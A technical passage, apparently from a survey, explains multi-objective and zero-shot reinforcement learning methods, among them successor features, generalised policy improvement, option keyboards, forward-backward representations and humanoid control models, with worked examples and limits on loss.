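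One of those rival methods always trained next on the weights for which its stored policies got the least reward. It made good progress at first in a grid of four rooms but stopped too early in all three environments. Low reward may only mean that a task is hard, in which case more training on it does not help. SFOLS instead chooses weights by how much performance could still improve.

A coverage set can grow exponentially with the number of features, and so can the number of corner weights. Suppose a robot passes through ten rooms and may take one of two items in each, and each of the 20 items has its own feature. The best choice in each room depends on which of two weights is larger, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different best policies, and a coverage set needs all of them. If taking an item is a single action, GPI needs only one of these policies. The rest of the run under that stored policy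 is the same whichever item the robot takes, so GPI picks the item with the larger weight.

### Fewer base policies with the option keyboard

*Option Keyboard Basis*, a method that Alegre and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses this by building a set of base policies for the option keyboard, whose meta-policy can send different weights in different states. The agent starts with one base policy, for example for equal weights. It then trains the meta-policy, which here receives the operator's weights as well as the state, and checks the corner weights for tasks that the keyboard still can't solve. If it finds any, it trains a new base policy for one of them, discards any base policies that have become redundant, and returns to training the meta-policy. Otherwise it stops.

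The check compares following the keyboard throughout with taking an action a once in a given state and then going back to the keyboard. If the single departure earns more reward, and more training would not improve the meta-policy, then the keyboard cannot produce action a in that state and needs another base policy.

In the two-door example, the first base policy would be the one for item 3. Its list is (0.8, 0.8) for the left door and (0.6, 0.6) for the right, so the robot goes left under any allowed weights and then takes whichever item scores highest. The robot does as well with this one base policy as it would with a coverage set of three policies.

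Alegre and colleagues prove that the finished keyboard is optimal for every allowed weight vector and never needs more base policies than a coverage set contains. It may need just as many, for instance when each task requires the robot to go down a different corridor, because combining policies for other corridors doesn't help.

The theorem assumes that every base policy is optimal for its own task, and that training finds an optimal meta-policy whenever one exists. If training stops too soon, a profitable departure may only mean that the meta-policy is still poor. In the experiments, the agent trained the meta-policy for a fixed five rounds per loop and checked only a random sample of recorded moves, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to the results.

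The count in the theorem also includes only base policies. The meta-policy still has to learn what to do at the corner weights, of which there may be exponentially many. However, a meta-policy is often easier to learn than a base policy, and Alegre and colleagues report that total computing time was similar to or lower than that of competing methods.

They gave every method the same amount of experience per round, and their own agent had to spend half of it on the meta-policy. They tested all methods on weights spread evenly over the allowed range:

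- In Minecart, a cart collects two kinds of ore and tries to save fuel. The keyboard agent came close to the best possible results with two or three base policies.
- In Highway, a car earns rewards for speed and for keeping to the right-hand lane, and loses some for changing lanes. The keyboard agent again did best, and a version that chose its training tasks at random did clearly worse.
- In FetchPickAndPlace, a robot arm moves a block, and each feature is the block's distance from one target, counted as a negative number. As the number of targets rose from two to four, six and eight, the keyboard agent's lead over SFOLS grew.

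In the last test, however, the version with randomly chosen tasks caught up as the number of features rose. The advantage over SFOLS at eight features therefore seems to come mostly from the meta-policy and much less from the careful choice of tasks.

The same base policies can also serve some goals that no fixed weights express. Alegre and colleagues placed five items of each of two types in a 10 × 10 grid and asked the agent to collect every item of one type before touching the other. The best behaviour is to act on one set of weights until the first type is gone, then switch to another. They prove that the keyboard can represent the best behaviour for any goal where the right action in each state is the best one under some allowed weights. The agent solved the task, while a standard algorithm that learned from scratch failed. But the agent first had to train a new meta-policy on the task,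 so this was not zero-shot.

### Compromises that no weights select

A complete coverage set contains a best policy for every weight vector, but it can omit a policy that an operator would reasonably prefer. Suppose a robot has three possible policies, with feature totals of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the weights are w and 1 − w, the policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no non-negative weights select the balanced policy. As the operator raises w past 0.5, the robot switches from collecting only the second feature to collecting only the first.

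If the balanced policy collects (6, 6) instead, it wins when w is between 0.4 and 0.6:

| First weight | Result if the balanced policy gives (4, 4) | Result if it gives (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| 0.45 | (0, 10) | (6, 6) |
| 0.55 | (10, 0) | (6, 6) |
| 0.7 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |

The behaviour still changes in steps. Moving w from 0.41 to 0.59 has no effect, while moving it from 0.39 to 0.41 changes the totals from (0, 10) to (6, 6). *SURF* (2026) notes that evenly spaced outcomes are harder to find by adjusting the weights when many nearby weights give nearly identical results.

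*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may reasonably prefer the third site because it partly satisfies two clients. But if that site is poor enough, a profit-maximising program will not choose it, whatever the prices of the two minerals.

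How often this happens depends on the environment. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) used a version of Deep Sea Treasure in which the intermediate treasures are worth too little for any weights to select them. It has ten best trade-offs, outcomes where the submarine can't gain on one feature without losing on the other. Training with 11 evenly spaced weightings found only two, the nearest treasure and the farthest. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva used a version with different treasure values, in which weights can select all ten. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (2021) adds fuel as a third feature and finds that no weights can select 9 of the 25 best trade-offs.

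Shah and Jeewa also tried a non-linear rule, meant to minimise the largest weighted shortfall of any feature from its ideal value. In principle this rule can select any best trade-off, but in their experiment it found only three of the ten. An algorithm that tracks many trade-offs without weights found nine, but it needs a table of all states and was impractical in their larger environment. In that environment, the non-linear rule found fewer trade-offs than ordinary weights did.

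### Tossing a coin

One reply is to choose a policy at random before each run. If the robot tosses a coin to pick one of the two extreme policies and follows it to the end, it collects (5, 5) on average, more of both features than the balanced policy's (4, 4). The survey shows that, in general, mixtures of policies from a coverage set can match or beat every other policy on average. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a mixture never needs more policies than there are features, as long as the owner always prefers more of a feature when the others stay the same.

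Only the average is balanced, though. In any single run the robot collects 10 of one feature and none of the other, so one of the mining company's clients gets nothing. The survey also mentions medical treatment, where it may be wrong to choose what a patient receives by tossing a coin. The operator also can't select a mixture by setting the weights. At (0.5, 0.5) the two extreme policies are tied and the robot picks one using its tie-breaking rule, so the operator needs a separate command to make it toss a coin.

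If the choice comes up repeatedly within a run, the robot can alternate between options instead. The survey describes an agent that chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on every move. Alternating between the first two gives more of both features than always taking the third, if the discount factor is above 0.5.

### Changing the weights along the way

An option keyboard can produce this kind of alternation by sending (1, 0) on one move and (0, 1) on the next. It can't help when the robot faces a single choice between finished outcomes, because a single set of weights then has to rank the right outcome first.

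Negative weights can sometimes select a balanced outcome that positive weights cannot. With weights of (−1, −1), the outcomes (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) score −10, −10 and −8, so the robot picks (4, 4). But if it can also choose (0, 0), that outcome scores highest under these weights, and no other weights, positive or negative, select (4, 4). Alegre and colleagues use a similar choice between four outcomes to prove that some tasks are beyond any option keyboard, whatever policies it stores.

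### Non-linear goals

The owner could also state the goal directly, for instance as "make the smaller of the two totals as large as possible", but this is still ambiguous. The coin-tossing robot averages (5, 5), so its smaller average is 5, which beats the balanced policy's 4. But its smaller total in every run is 0. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish two readings of such a goal: score the average outcome, or score each outcome and then average the scores. The first suits a company that processes thousands of jobs a day, and the second suits a patient who has a treatment once. The two readings always agree for weighted sums.

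A designer can turn a non-linear preference about single moves into extra features, as with the robot's preferred speed. A preference about totals is harder to handle, since the value of the next item depends on what the robot already has. In the survey's example, an agent chooses between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5), and the goal is to make the smaller of its two totals as large as possible. If it has already collected (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). If it has collected (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with (5, 5). A policy that doesn't keep track of past rewards can't get both cases right.

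Mertens and colleagues argue that real problems often involve several of these preferences at once. They simulated a monthly rota for three workers handling toxic substances, where a dose can do harm within a day, over a month or over years. A program that optimised for monthly totals rotated the workers and kept all three near the safety threshold. One that optimised for long-run averages protected the two most skilled workers at the expense of the third. One that combined all three timescales gave the third worker the most toxic job even more often. Each rota came from a different learning algorithm, so the goals may not explain all of the differences, but including more of the relevant timescales in the goal did not ensure a fair result.

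An agent can pursue some non-linear goals without further training. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) trained a single network on recorded experience to produce a large family of policies, many of them partly random. Given a new goal, the agent samples 1,024 of these policies, uses a learned model to predict which states each would visit, and follows the one it predicts will do best. In a simple test environment, it scored 0.90 at exploring as widely as possible, while an earlier method with almost deterministic policies scored 0.37. Both scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards. When the goal included a constraint, the new method averaged 0.65 and the old one 0, but the results varied so much between runs that the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

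In theory, the family contains a nearly optimal policy for any smooth goal of this type, but only if the network has unlimited capacity, and the search still has to find that policy. The goals also concern the states that a policy visits on average. A mining company could use this method to ask for balanced output over many runs, but it could not be sure that both clients would get something from each run.

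## One network for every weighting

In the ten-room example, a coverage set needed 1,024 separate policies. A single neural network can replace them if it takes a weight vector as input along with the state. Training on the weights (0.5, 0.5) then also affects its output for (0.6, 0.4), and the network can produce a behaviour for weights it never trained on.

### Two roles for the weights

Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, trained a network that outputs successor features ψ(s, a, z). The vector z selects a policy, namely the best one for the weights z. The operator's weights w then score that policy, as before, by ψ(s, a, z)·w. Because the two vectors are separate, the agent can apply GPI to any set C of weight vectors:

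π(s) = argmax_a max_{z in C} ψ(s, a, z)·w

If C contains only w, the agent follows the network's estimate of the best behaviour under the operator's weights. If C contains the training weights, the method is ordinary GPI over the trained policies. C can also contain both, or a random sample of weights.

Borsa and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting behaviour can fall short of the best possible. One part of the limit grows with the distance between w and the nearest vector in C, and the other grows with the network's largest error for any vector in C. Including w in C removes the first part but may increase the second, since the network may be inaccurate for weights unlike those it was trained on.

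Borsa and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a traveller who has just arrived in a city. The best café serves no food and the best restaurant serves no coffee, but with a little research the traveller can find places that serve both. A coffee-only policy and a food-only policy never do the research, so GPI over these two doesn't either. This is the mistake the robot made with item 3 behind the left door. Borsa and colleagues kept the same two training tasks but also trained the network on policies for random weights in between. The network soon came close to the best result on 50 other preferences. This was possible because the agent records the reward features with every move, so it can use those records to learn about policies it has never followed.

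In a simulated room with four types of object, Borsa and colleagues trained the network on four weight vectors, each rewarding one type. It did well on new weights, even negative ones. GPI over the four training vectors worked better than querying the network directly. Adding the operator's own weights to C sometimes made the results worse, especially when some were negative, and they think errors in the network are a very likely cause. When they trained it on a wider spread of z, querying it directly worked almost as well as GPI.

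### Forward-backward representations

Someone still has to supply the reward features for this network. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) removed that requirement. Their agent explores without rewards and learns two functions, F ("forward") and B ("backward"), from which it can calculate a behaviour for a reward specified later.

The method starts from the *successor measure*, M^π(s, a, s′), which in a world with finitely many states is Dayan's table of expected discounted visits to each state s′, here counted after action a in state s. As before, multiplying the visits by the rewards and adding up gives the policy's value:

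Q^π(s, a) = Σ M^π(s, a, s′) r(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′. The table is far too large for most environments, so the agent approximates each entry by multiplying two short lists of d numbers:

M^{π_z}(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in which the agent is in s′, and π_z is the policy selected by z. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, F can be thought of as a summary of where the agent will go, and B as a summary of the possible routes to a state. Putting the product into the formula for Q gives

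Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·Σ r(s′)B(s′)ρ(s′) = F(s, a, z)·E[r(s)B(s)]

The average on the right depends only on the reward, and it serves as the command:

z_r = E[r(s)B(s)]

The last step is to define π_z as the policy that always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. If the agent receives z_r, this score is the policy's own action value under r. The policy therefore takes the best action according to its own values, so policy improvement would not change it, and it is optimal for r.

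Training needs no rewards because the successor measure satisfies a Bellman equation that doesn't contain them. The agent picks a random z, a recorded move and an unrelated state s′, and adjusts F and B so that the visits to s′ predicted before the move agree with those predicted after it. To issue a command later, the operator supplies a reward function or a sample of rewarded states, or can set z = B(g) to send the agent to a state g.

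### Commands add up, behaviours don't

Since z_r is an average, the command for a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of the commands:

z for (αr₁ + βr₂) = αz₁ + βz₂

Touati and Ollivier used this to direct an agent to a goal while avoiding certain places. They took B(goal) and subtracted a multiple of B(place) for each forbidden place. The agent steered round these places in mazes and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, although it had never trained on such a task.

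Because z appears twice in the score F(s, a, z)·z, changing it changes both how the agent scores the future and which future it expects. The behaviour is therefore not a weighted sum. With z = B(g₀) + B(g₁), for example, the agent went to the nearer of two goals. An agent that added the best values for each goal would make the errors described earlier for the plain sum. The correct behaviour is harder for the operator to predict, however, since a small change in α can redirect the agent from one goal to the other.

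How much a command can express depends on d. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) point out that on a ring of cells, two features are enough to send an agent to any cell. Suppose twelve cells are arranged like the hours on a clock, and the robot moves one cell either way on each turn. The features are the cosine and sine of the cell's angle, so 12 o'clock is (1, 0), 3 o'clock is (0, 1) and 9 o'clock is (0, −1). Each cell's pair of features works as the command to go there, because the reward it implies is highest at that cell and falls off on both sides.

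But suppose the operator wants the robot at either 12 or 3 o'clock. The two commands add up to (1, 1), which implies a reward of 1 at 12 and 3 o'clock and about 1.37 at 1 and 2 o'clock. The robot therefore moves back and forth between 1 and 2 o'clock and never reaches either goal. If the operator wants it at either 3 or 9 o'clock, the commands add up to (0, 0), which implies a reward of 0 in every cell. Touati and Ollivier note that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero.

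Larger values of d make the commands more precise. In a grid maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. Di Ventura and colleagues write that forward-backward representations can in theory represent any reward, whereas universal successor features are limited to the features supplied. The difference is smaller in practice. Touati and colleagues show that F consists of the successor features for features calculated from B, so for any finite d the policies are guaranteed to be optimal only for rewards in the span of B.

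### How well it works

Touati and colleagues also ran the first broad comparison, testing forward-backward representations and ten ways of learning features for successor features on 13 tasks, including walking, running and jumping with simulated bodies. All but one of the methods learned from the same three sets of recorded, reward-free experience. For most tasks, the agent then received 10,000 states with their rewards. As a baseline, they trained a standard algorithm on the same recordings with the rewards included.

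The forward-backward agent reached 81% of the yardstick's score on average. The runner-up, at 74%, used features from the environment's transition graph, as the Laplacian Keyboard does. Most of the others were inconsistent. Several failed in a maze because they learned features close to the agent's coordinates (x, y). These describe its position perfectly, but a weighted sum of x and y can only reward going as far as possible in one direction, so it can't reward reaching a spot in the middle. All the environments were deterministic, and the experiments were small by the standards of robotics.

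Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) are more sceptical. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, they prove that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs, and that with a smaller d the error can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. For example, multiplying the reward for the "3 or 9" command by a thousand makes the error a thousand times larger, while the command stays at zero.

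They also question the training. F depends on the policies, which in turn depend on F, so the usual proof of convergence doesn't apply. In a test with only three states, errors remained after 100,000 training steps, and the resulting policies differed from the optimal ones. Their simpler version learns F and B for one fixed policy, the one that produced the data, and improves on it once. In theory this is weaker, because one round of improvement can miss a lot, as the corridor robot in cell 1 showed. Yet it beat the original in eight of ten domains, by a factor of about 1.4 on average, apparently because stable training mattered more in these tests than the original's stronger guarantee.

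### Humanoid robots

Researchers call a model like this a *behavioural foundation model* if it trains once, without a set task, and can then carry out many different tasks. The term covers different methods. *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025), for instance, uses it for a generative model that learns from recorded behaviour.

With a body as unstable as a human's, random exploration rarely produces useful data, and forward-backward training tends to collapse to a few poor policies. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues addressed this with recordings of human movement in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025). They turn each recording into a command by averaging B over its frames. A second network learns to distinguish the agent's movements from the human ones, and the agent earns a bonus for movements that this network classifies as human.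 The resulting model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated humanoid with 23 movable body parts. Its commands can come from a reward, a pose or a motion to imitate, and it is competitive with methods trained for a single task.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a real robot, the Unitree G1, in *BFM-Zero*. They combined a reward for walking backwards with one for raising the arms, and the robot did both at once. This was a demonstration on selected tasks, so it gives no success rate. In simulation, they compared the model with an idealised version that had full information and unvarying physics. The deployable model did about 2% worse at imitating motions, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse at maximising rewards. The loss was therefore largest for reward-based commands, the kind an operator would weight.

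One reason may be that the agent calculates z by averaging over a random sample of states, so the same reward can produce a different z each time. Li and colleagues present this as a source of variety, because one arm-raising reward led to several postures. But with one locomotion reward, a few repetitions did very badly. An operator can avoid this by calculating z once, testing it and storing it for reuse.

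The operator's command is also only part of what this robot maximises. During training, its policy learned to maximise

F·z + λ_D Q_D + λ_R Q_R

where Q_D is the value of moving like a human and Q_R penalises undesirable behaviour such as pushing a joint to its limit. The designers fixed λ_D and λ_R in advance. This protects the robot from careless commands, but it also means that the behaviour may not be the best one for the reward the operator stated. *OMG* (2026) describes Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero as operating close to low-level movement, and adds a separate layer that translates language or audio into motions.

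### Which commands to practise

These networks usually train on random commands z. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that most of this training is wasted. A command may have 50 entries, while the physically possible behaviours differ in only a few directions. A random command is then nearly perpendicular to all of those directions, so every behaviour gets almost the same score and the agent can't tell good from bad. They prove that the average variance of the scores equals the total variance of the behaviours' features divided by d, the number of entries in z. For the same total, raising d from 5 to 50 cuts the average variance of the scores to a tenth.

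To fix this, they take commands from the recorded data. They add up the discounted features of a stretch of behaviour and scale the result to length 1. This raised zero-shot performance by 20% on average across several methods and environments. They point out that benchmark tasks tend to be physically plausible movements, which suits the method. The network would get less practice than before on unusual commands, such as one to avoid what the recorded agent normally did.

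In the ordinary method, only the direction of z matters. Bagatella and colleagues also use its length to control how random the agent's actions are. At length zero the actions are completely random, and the policy becomes more deterministic as the length approaches 1. The agent can therefore represent a policy that takes two actions equally often, which is the best way to explore a world with one state and two actions. No formula gives z directly for non-linear goals like this one, so the agent has to search through policies, 1,024 of them in Bagatella and colleagues' work, for one that meets the goal.

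### The Laplacian Keyboard

The methods so far in this section use one command from start to finish, so they cannot handle a reward outside the span. Chandrasekar and Machado combine a universal successor-feature network with the option keyboard to overcome this limit.

Their features come from the *transition graph*, in which every state is a point and a line joins two states if the agent can move between them. The graph has a matrix called the Laplacian,

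L = I − P

where I is the identity matrix and P contains the probabilities of moving between states in the recorded data, made symmetric. The eigenvectors of L are patterns like those behind the eigenoptions. The first is constant, the next few vary slowly across the environment, and later ones alternate more and more rapidly. On the clock-face ring, the two slowest patterns after the constant one are the cosine and sine used above. In large environments, a network learns the first k patterns from recorded moves.

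A reward that varies smoothly from state to state is close to a weighted sum of these patterns, whereas a reward in one isolated cell is not. Chandrasekar and Machado prove that the optimal values under the true reward and under its approximation differ by at most

‖r‖_G / ((1 − γ)√λ_k)

Here λ_k is the largest eigenvalue among the patterns used, and ‖r‖_G measures how abruptly the reward changes between neighbouring states:

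‖r‖_G² = ½ Σ P(i, j)(r(i) − r(j))²

The limit shows which quantities matter, but its value can be very loose. For a reward of 1 in a single cell of the ring, with γ = 0.9 and the first three patterns, ‖r‖_G is 1, λ_k is about 0.13, and the limit is about 27. But no behaviour can earn more than about 5.3, because the robot has to keep moving and can collect the reward only on every second move. Even with all twelve patterns, which reproduce the reward exactly, the limit is still about 7.

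For rewards outside the span, a meta-policy sends the network a new weight vector every few moves. On the ring, it could send the robot to 12 o'clock with (1, 0) and keep it nearby, which the fixed weight vector (1, 1) fails to do. The meta-policy has to learn this from the task's reward, so this part of the method is not zero-shot.

Chandrasekar and Machado tested both parts on 12 tasks with three simulated bodies. With 50 features and no meta-policy, the scores on one of the datasets were similar to those of forward-backward representations, and the difference was not statistically significant. More features did not always help. The four-legged body did best with just one, which tracked the height of its torso.

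They then trained a meta-policy for 200,000 moves on each task. The table gives averages for the same dataset. The last column is the reward collected during those moves divided by the reward a standard algorithm collected while learning from scratch.

| Body | Gain over zero-shot, 10 features | Gain over zero-shot, 50 features | Reward relative to learning from scratch, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
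| Cheetah | 15% | 0% | 1.3 |
| Four-legged | 3% | 26% | 2.9 |
| Walker | 447% | 72% | 2.1 |

The largest percentages partly reflect poor starting points. With a single feature, the cheetah's average gain was over 14,000%, but it collected only 0.6 times as much reward as the algorithm that learned from scratch. On some tasks the meta-policy ended up worse than the zero-shot behaviour, which Chandrasekar and Machado attribute mainly to stopping every option after a fixed number of moves. The comparison with learning from scratch does not count the experience used to train the features and the network.

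In the grid where an agent must collect all items of one type before the other, the Laplacian Keyboard, whose features came from a random walk, performed almost as well as Option Keyboard Basis, which had hand-made features for the items.

### Features, commands and data

The approaches differ in what they ask of a designer and what they show an operator:

| Approach | Who chooses the features | What a person can read in the command | Data needed |
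|---|---|---|---|
| Universal successor features with hand-made features | The designer | One weight per named feature | Moves with every feature recorded |
| Forward-backward representations | The training process | Numbers without names | Varied moves without rewards, then a reward function or samples |
| Humanoid models | The training process, with fixed extra terms from the designers | Numbers without names, though a pose or motion behind them is easy to inspect | A simulator and recordings of human movement, then a reward, pose or motion |
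| Laplacian Keyboard | The training process, from the transition graph | Weights on patterns, which a person can plot in a small grid | Varied moves without rewards, then reward samples or practice on the task |

An operator of a forward-backward agent can still use readable weights by defining rewards such as "walk backwards" and "raise the arms", choosing α and β, and letting the software calculate z. However, that calculation may lose part of the reward. The operator can check for this before the agent moves, because z and B also determine the reward the agent will pursue. For "12 or 3" on the ring, comparing that reward with the specified one cell by cell would show that the highest reward had moved to 1 and 2 o'clock.

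## When a combined behaviour can be relied on

An agent that uses generalised policy improvement (GPI) does at least as well as every policy it has stored. An operator about to send new weights would rather know how far the agent's reward could fall short of the best possible. Barreto and colleagues proved two upper limits on this shortfall, one in their 2016 paper on successor features and one in 2018.

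### Two limits on the loss

For the earlier limit, Barreto and colleagues assume that the new reward is an exact weighted sum of the features, and that each stored policy is the best one for its own weight vector w_j. If no stored value is wrong by more than ε, the loss under the new weights w is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

Here φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector that a single move can produce, and min_j ‖w − w_j‖ is the distance from the new weights w to the nearest weights used in training.

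In an example with γ = 0.9, feature lists and weight vectors have length at most 1, the nearest trained weights are 0.2 away, and the stored values are accurate to within 0.1. The loss is then at most 20 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 6. No move can earn more than 1, so no behaviour can be worth more than 10. If the best behaviour is worth 10, the agent is guaranteed at least 4. If the best is worth only 6, the guaranteed minimum is zero, which a robot might also get by standing still.

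The distance between the weights accounts for 4 of the 6. Moving the weights by 0.2 changes the reward for any move by at most 0.2, and therefore the value of any policy by at most 2. The nearest stored policy was the best one under its own weights. Under the new weights, its value may fall by up to 2 and another policy's may rise by up to 2, so it may be worth up to 4 less than the best policy. The errors in the stored values account for the other 2.

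This calculation leaves out any benefit GPI gets from combining policies. An agent that followed the nearest stored policy from start to finish would have a limit of 4, which is better than GPI's 6, because it could pick that policy by its weights and would need no value estimates.

In 2018, Barreto and colleagues dropped the assumption that the features can express the new reward. If r is the reward the operator wants, r_w the weighted sum that stands in for it, and r_j the reward for the j-th stored policy, the loss is at most

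2/(1 − γ) × (‖r − r_w‖ + min_j ‖r_w − r_j‖ + ε)

where ‖ ‖ now means the largest difference on any move. If the wanted reward differs from its stand-in by up to 0.1, the limit in the example rises from 6 to 8. (The limit for the Laplacian Keyboard, given earlier, also covers rewards outside the span, but it depends on how abruptly the reward changes between neighbouring states.)

### What so loose a guarantee is worth

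To guarantee a loss of no more than 1, a designer would have to keep the sum of the distance and the value error to at most 0.05. With exact values and two non-negative weights that add up to 1, this takes 15 evenly spaced policies. With three such weights it takes at least 111, and the number grows exponentially as more weights are added. If the value error is more than 0.05, no number of policies can provide the guarantee.

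Agents usually lose much less than the limit allows. In the two-door example with item 3, the weights (0.5, 0.5) are 0.71 away from the nearest trained weights. Only one move earns a reward, so the same reasoning limits the loss to 1.6, twice what the best item is worth. The robot loses 0.2. In the grid where the agent had to seek coffee and avoid food, the new weights (1, −1) were 1 away from (1, 0), so with γ = 0.9 the limit would be 20 or more. The combined policy still reached over 70% of what Q-learning achieved after a million moves.

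The limits are of little use as numbers to quote, but they help show what can go wrong and which policies to store. Barreto and colleagues suggest learning a new policy only when the new weights are farther than some threshold from all the stored ones or, if memory is full, overwriting the policy with the nearest weights. The weight vectors should be rescaled before measuring the distance, because (1, 1) and (0.1, 0.1) make the same behaviour optimal but lie 1.27 apart.

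### When the weights express the wrong reward

A combined behaviour can perform badly when the reward is outside the span, as it does for the robot with a preferred speed of 1. The fitted reward is highest at speed 2, so the robot moves at that speed throughout and earns about 3.7 in total, when it could have earned 10. The fitted reward is wrong by up to 0.65, which adds 13 to the limit.

In the room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons, however, the agent generally lost little when its features could not give two of the four types different rewards. Barreto and colleagues describe this as a smooth degradation, in line with their theorem. The results probably differ because the room's fitted rewards still led the agent towards mostly the right objects, while the fitted reward for speed peaks in the wrong place. The size of the error matters less than whether it changes which behaviour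 scores highest. A low average error in the regression does not show that the highest-scoring behaviour is unchanged, because the theorem depends on the largest error on any move, including moves missing from the sample.

### Values that are too high

When a single network serves all weights, its estimates also get worse with distance from the training weights. *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2022) gives the example of an agent trained to approach certain goals and then told to move away from them. The new weights have the opposite sign from any in training, so the network's successor features for them may be badly wrong.

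The maximum in GPI makes this worse, because it picks out estimates that are too high. Suppose four actions are all worth 0 under every stored policy, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score averages 0.10 with one stored policy, 0.22 with ten, and 0.32 with 250, the number the agent in the four rooms ended up with. This does no harm if the actions really are equal. But errors are usually larger for actions the agent has rarely tried, so it tends to choose those.

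Kim and colleagues use the training tasks to calculate a range that must contain the best possible value, and move any estimate outside the range to its nearest end. The lower end is GPI's score for the training policies, less an allowance for error. To find the upper end, they express the new weights as a weighted sum of the training weights. They then multiply each coefficient by the best value on its training task if the coefficient is positive, or by the worst conceivable value if it is negative, and add up the results.

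In the two-room example from the discussion of negative weights, the robot can get either coffee or food on the left, each worth 1, or food worth 0.6 on the right. With weights of −1 for coffee and 1 for food, the upper end for the left door is 1 for the food minus 0 for the coffee, since the robot can leave the coffee alone. The lower end is also 1, and both ends for the right door are 0.6. If the network wrongly scores the right door at 1.5, the correction cuts this to 0.6 and the robot goes left.

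The range is often much wider. Kim and colleagues calculate the worst possible value by assuming the lowest possible reward on every move forever. If a single move in the coffee task could earn −1, that value would be −10, and the upper end for the left door would rise from 1 to 11. The correction would then remove only absurd estimates. Even so, they report that the correction, which needs no further training, beat ordinary GPI by large margins in three environments, including a simulated arm and a room seen from the agent's own viewpoint.

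### A world that has changed

All the guarantees so far assume that actions still have the effects they had in training. Nikulski and colleagues extended the 2016 limit to an agent that knows how the dynamics have changed, but whose stored totals account for the change only in the first move. Suppose a probability of 0.01 shifts from one outcome to another on every move. With γ = 0.9 and weights of length 1, the limit on the loss rises by 40. The best and worst possible behaviour can differ by at most 20, so the limit no longer rules out any behaviour.

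Their theorem also differs from the earlier theorems in how it treats the stored policies. One stored policy with similar weights is enough when the reward changes, but when the dynamics change, the limit depends on the stored policy whose training conditions were least like the present ones. This is because any stored policy may produce the winning score. Adding a policy that learned on a different floor can therefore weaken the guarantee.

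In a test by Nikulski and colleagues, a robot on a 3 × 4 grid moved as intended with probability p and otherwise slipped sideways. They trained a universal successor-feature network with p at 0.65 and at 0.95, but gave it no input for how slippery the floor was. Its value estimates were most accurate slightly below p = 0.8, near the average of the two training values, although it had never been trained at that level. Its average error over all test conditions was 0.131, compared with 0.063 for their own method, which they gave the true slip probability.

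More accurate values did not always lead to better actions. One version of the method, trained with a single penalty per move, had the largest value error, 0.263, but chose the best action in 91.3% of states. Another, trained on a single slip probability, had an error of 0.186 but chose the best action in only 86.8%. An error that shifts the scores of all actions equally doesn't affect which action is chosen, but a small error in one action's score can. Designers should therefore test the chosen actions as well as the values.

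Scott Jeen ran a larger test in his doctoral thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. He trained forward-backward agents on three simulated bodies whose mass and damping were 0.5 or 1.5 times the usual values, then tested them at 1.0 and 2.0 times. At 1.0, between the training values, the agents matched a fully informed reference agent on two of the three bodies. At 2.0, outside the training range, they fell short of it on all three.

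### What the agent cannot see

Most of the theory assumes that the agent observes everything that matters. A corridor robot that can't detect whether the coffee is still there, for example, can't reliably estimate the value of going left. Jeen tested what happens when this assumption fails by disturbing the observations. In one version he added random noise, and in another he blanked out each observation with a probability of 20%. The forward-backward agent scored less than half as much as an agent with perfect observations in five of the six combinations of body and disturbance.

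Poor observations cause two separate failures in these agents. The agent may misjudge its situation and choose the wrong action for the goal it was given. It may also skilfully pursue a goal the operator did not ask for, because it calculates its command z from samples of rewarded observations, and errors in those samples carry over into z.

To fix this, Jeen gives each part of the agent a memory that summarises the last 32 observations and actions. With it, the agent came close to the reference on the four-legged body. It beat a simpler method that feeds in the last four observations and actions, except on the two-legged walker, where the two did about equally well. Memory also helped when mass and damping were changed, presumably because an agent can work out how heavy its body is from how it has just moved. Jeen used a fairly old type of memory, the gated recurrent unit, and training collapsed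 when he used newer types, such as transformers, in both halves of the network.

### Thin data

Agents that learn from recordings have particular difficulty with actions that nobody recorded. To value an action, the agent estimates the reward it will collect afterwards if it takes its preferred action in the next state. If the recordings never include that preferred action in that state, nothing corrects an estimate that is too high. The agent then prefers the action because of the error, and the error spreads to earlier states. Jeen found that as the dataset got smaller and less varied, the values a forward-backward agent predicted rose while the rewards it collected fell.

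Jeen demonstrated the problem in a maze by deleting every leftward move from the recordings. The recordings still contained enough information to reach either of two goals, but the agent reached neither. It reached both after he added a penalty during training that lowers the values of unrecorded actions for all commands at once.

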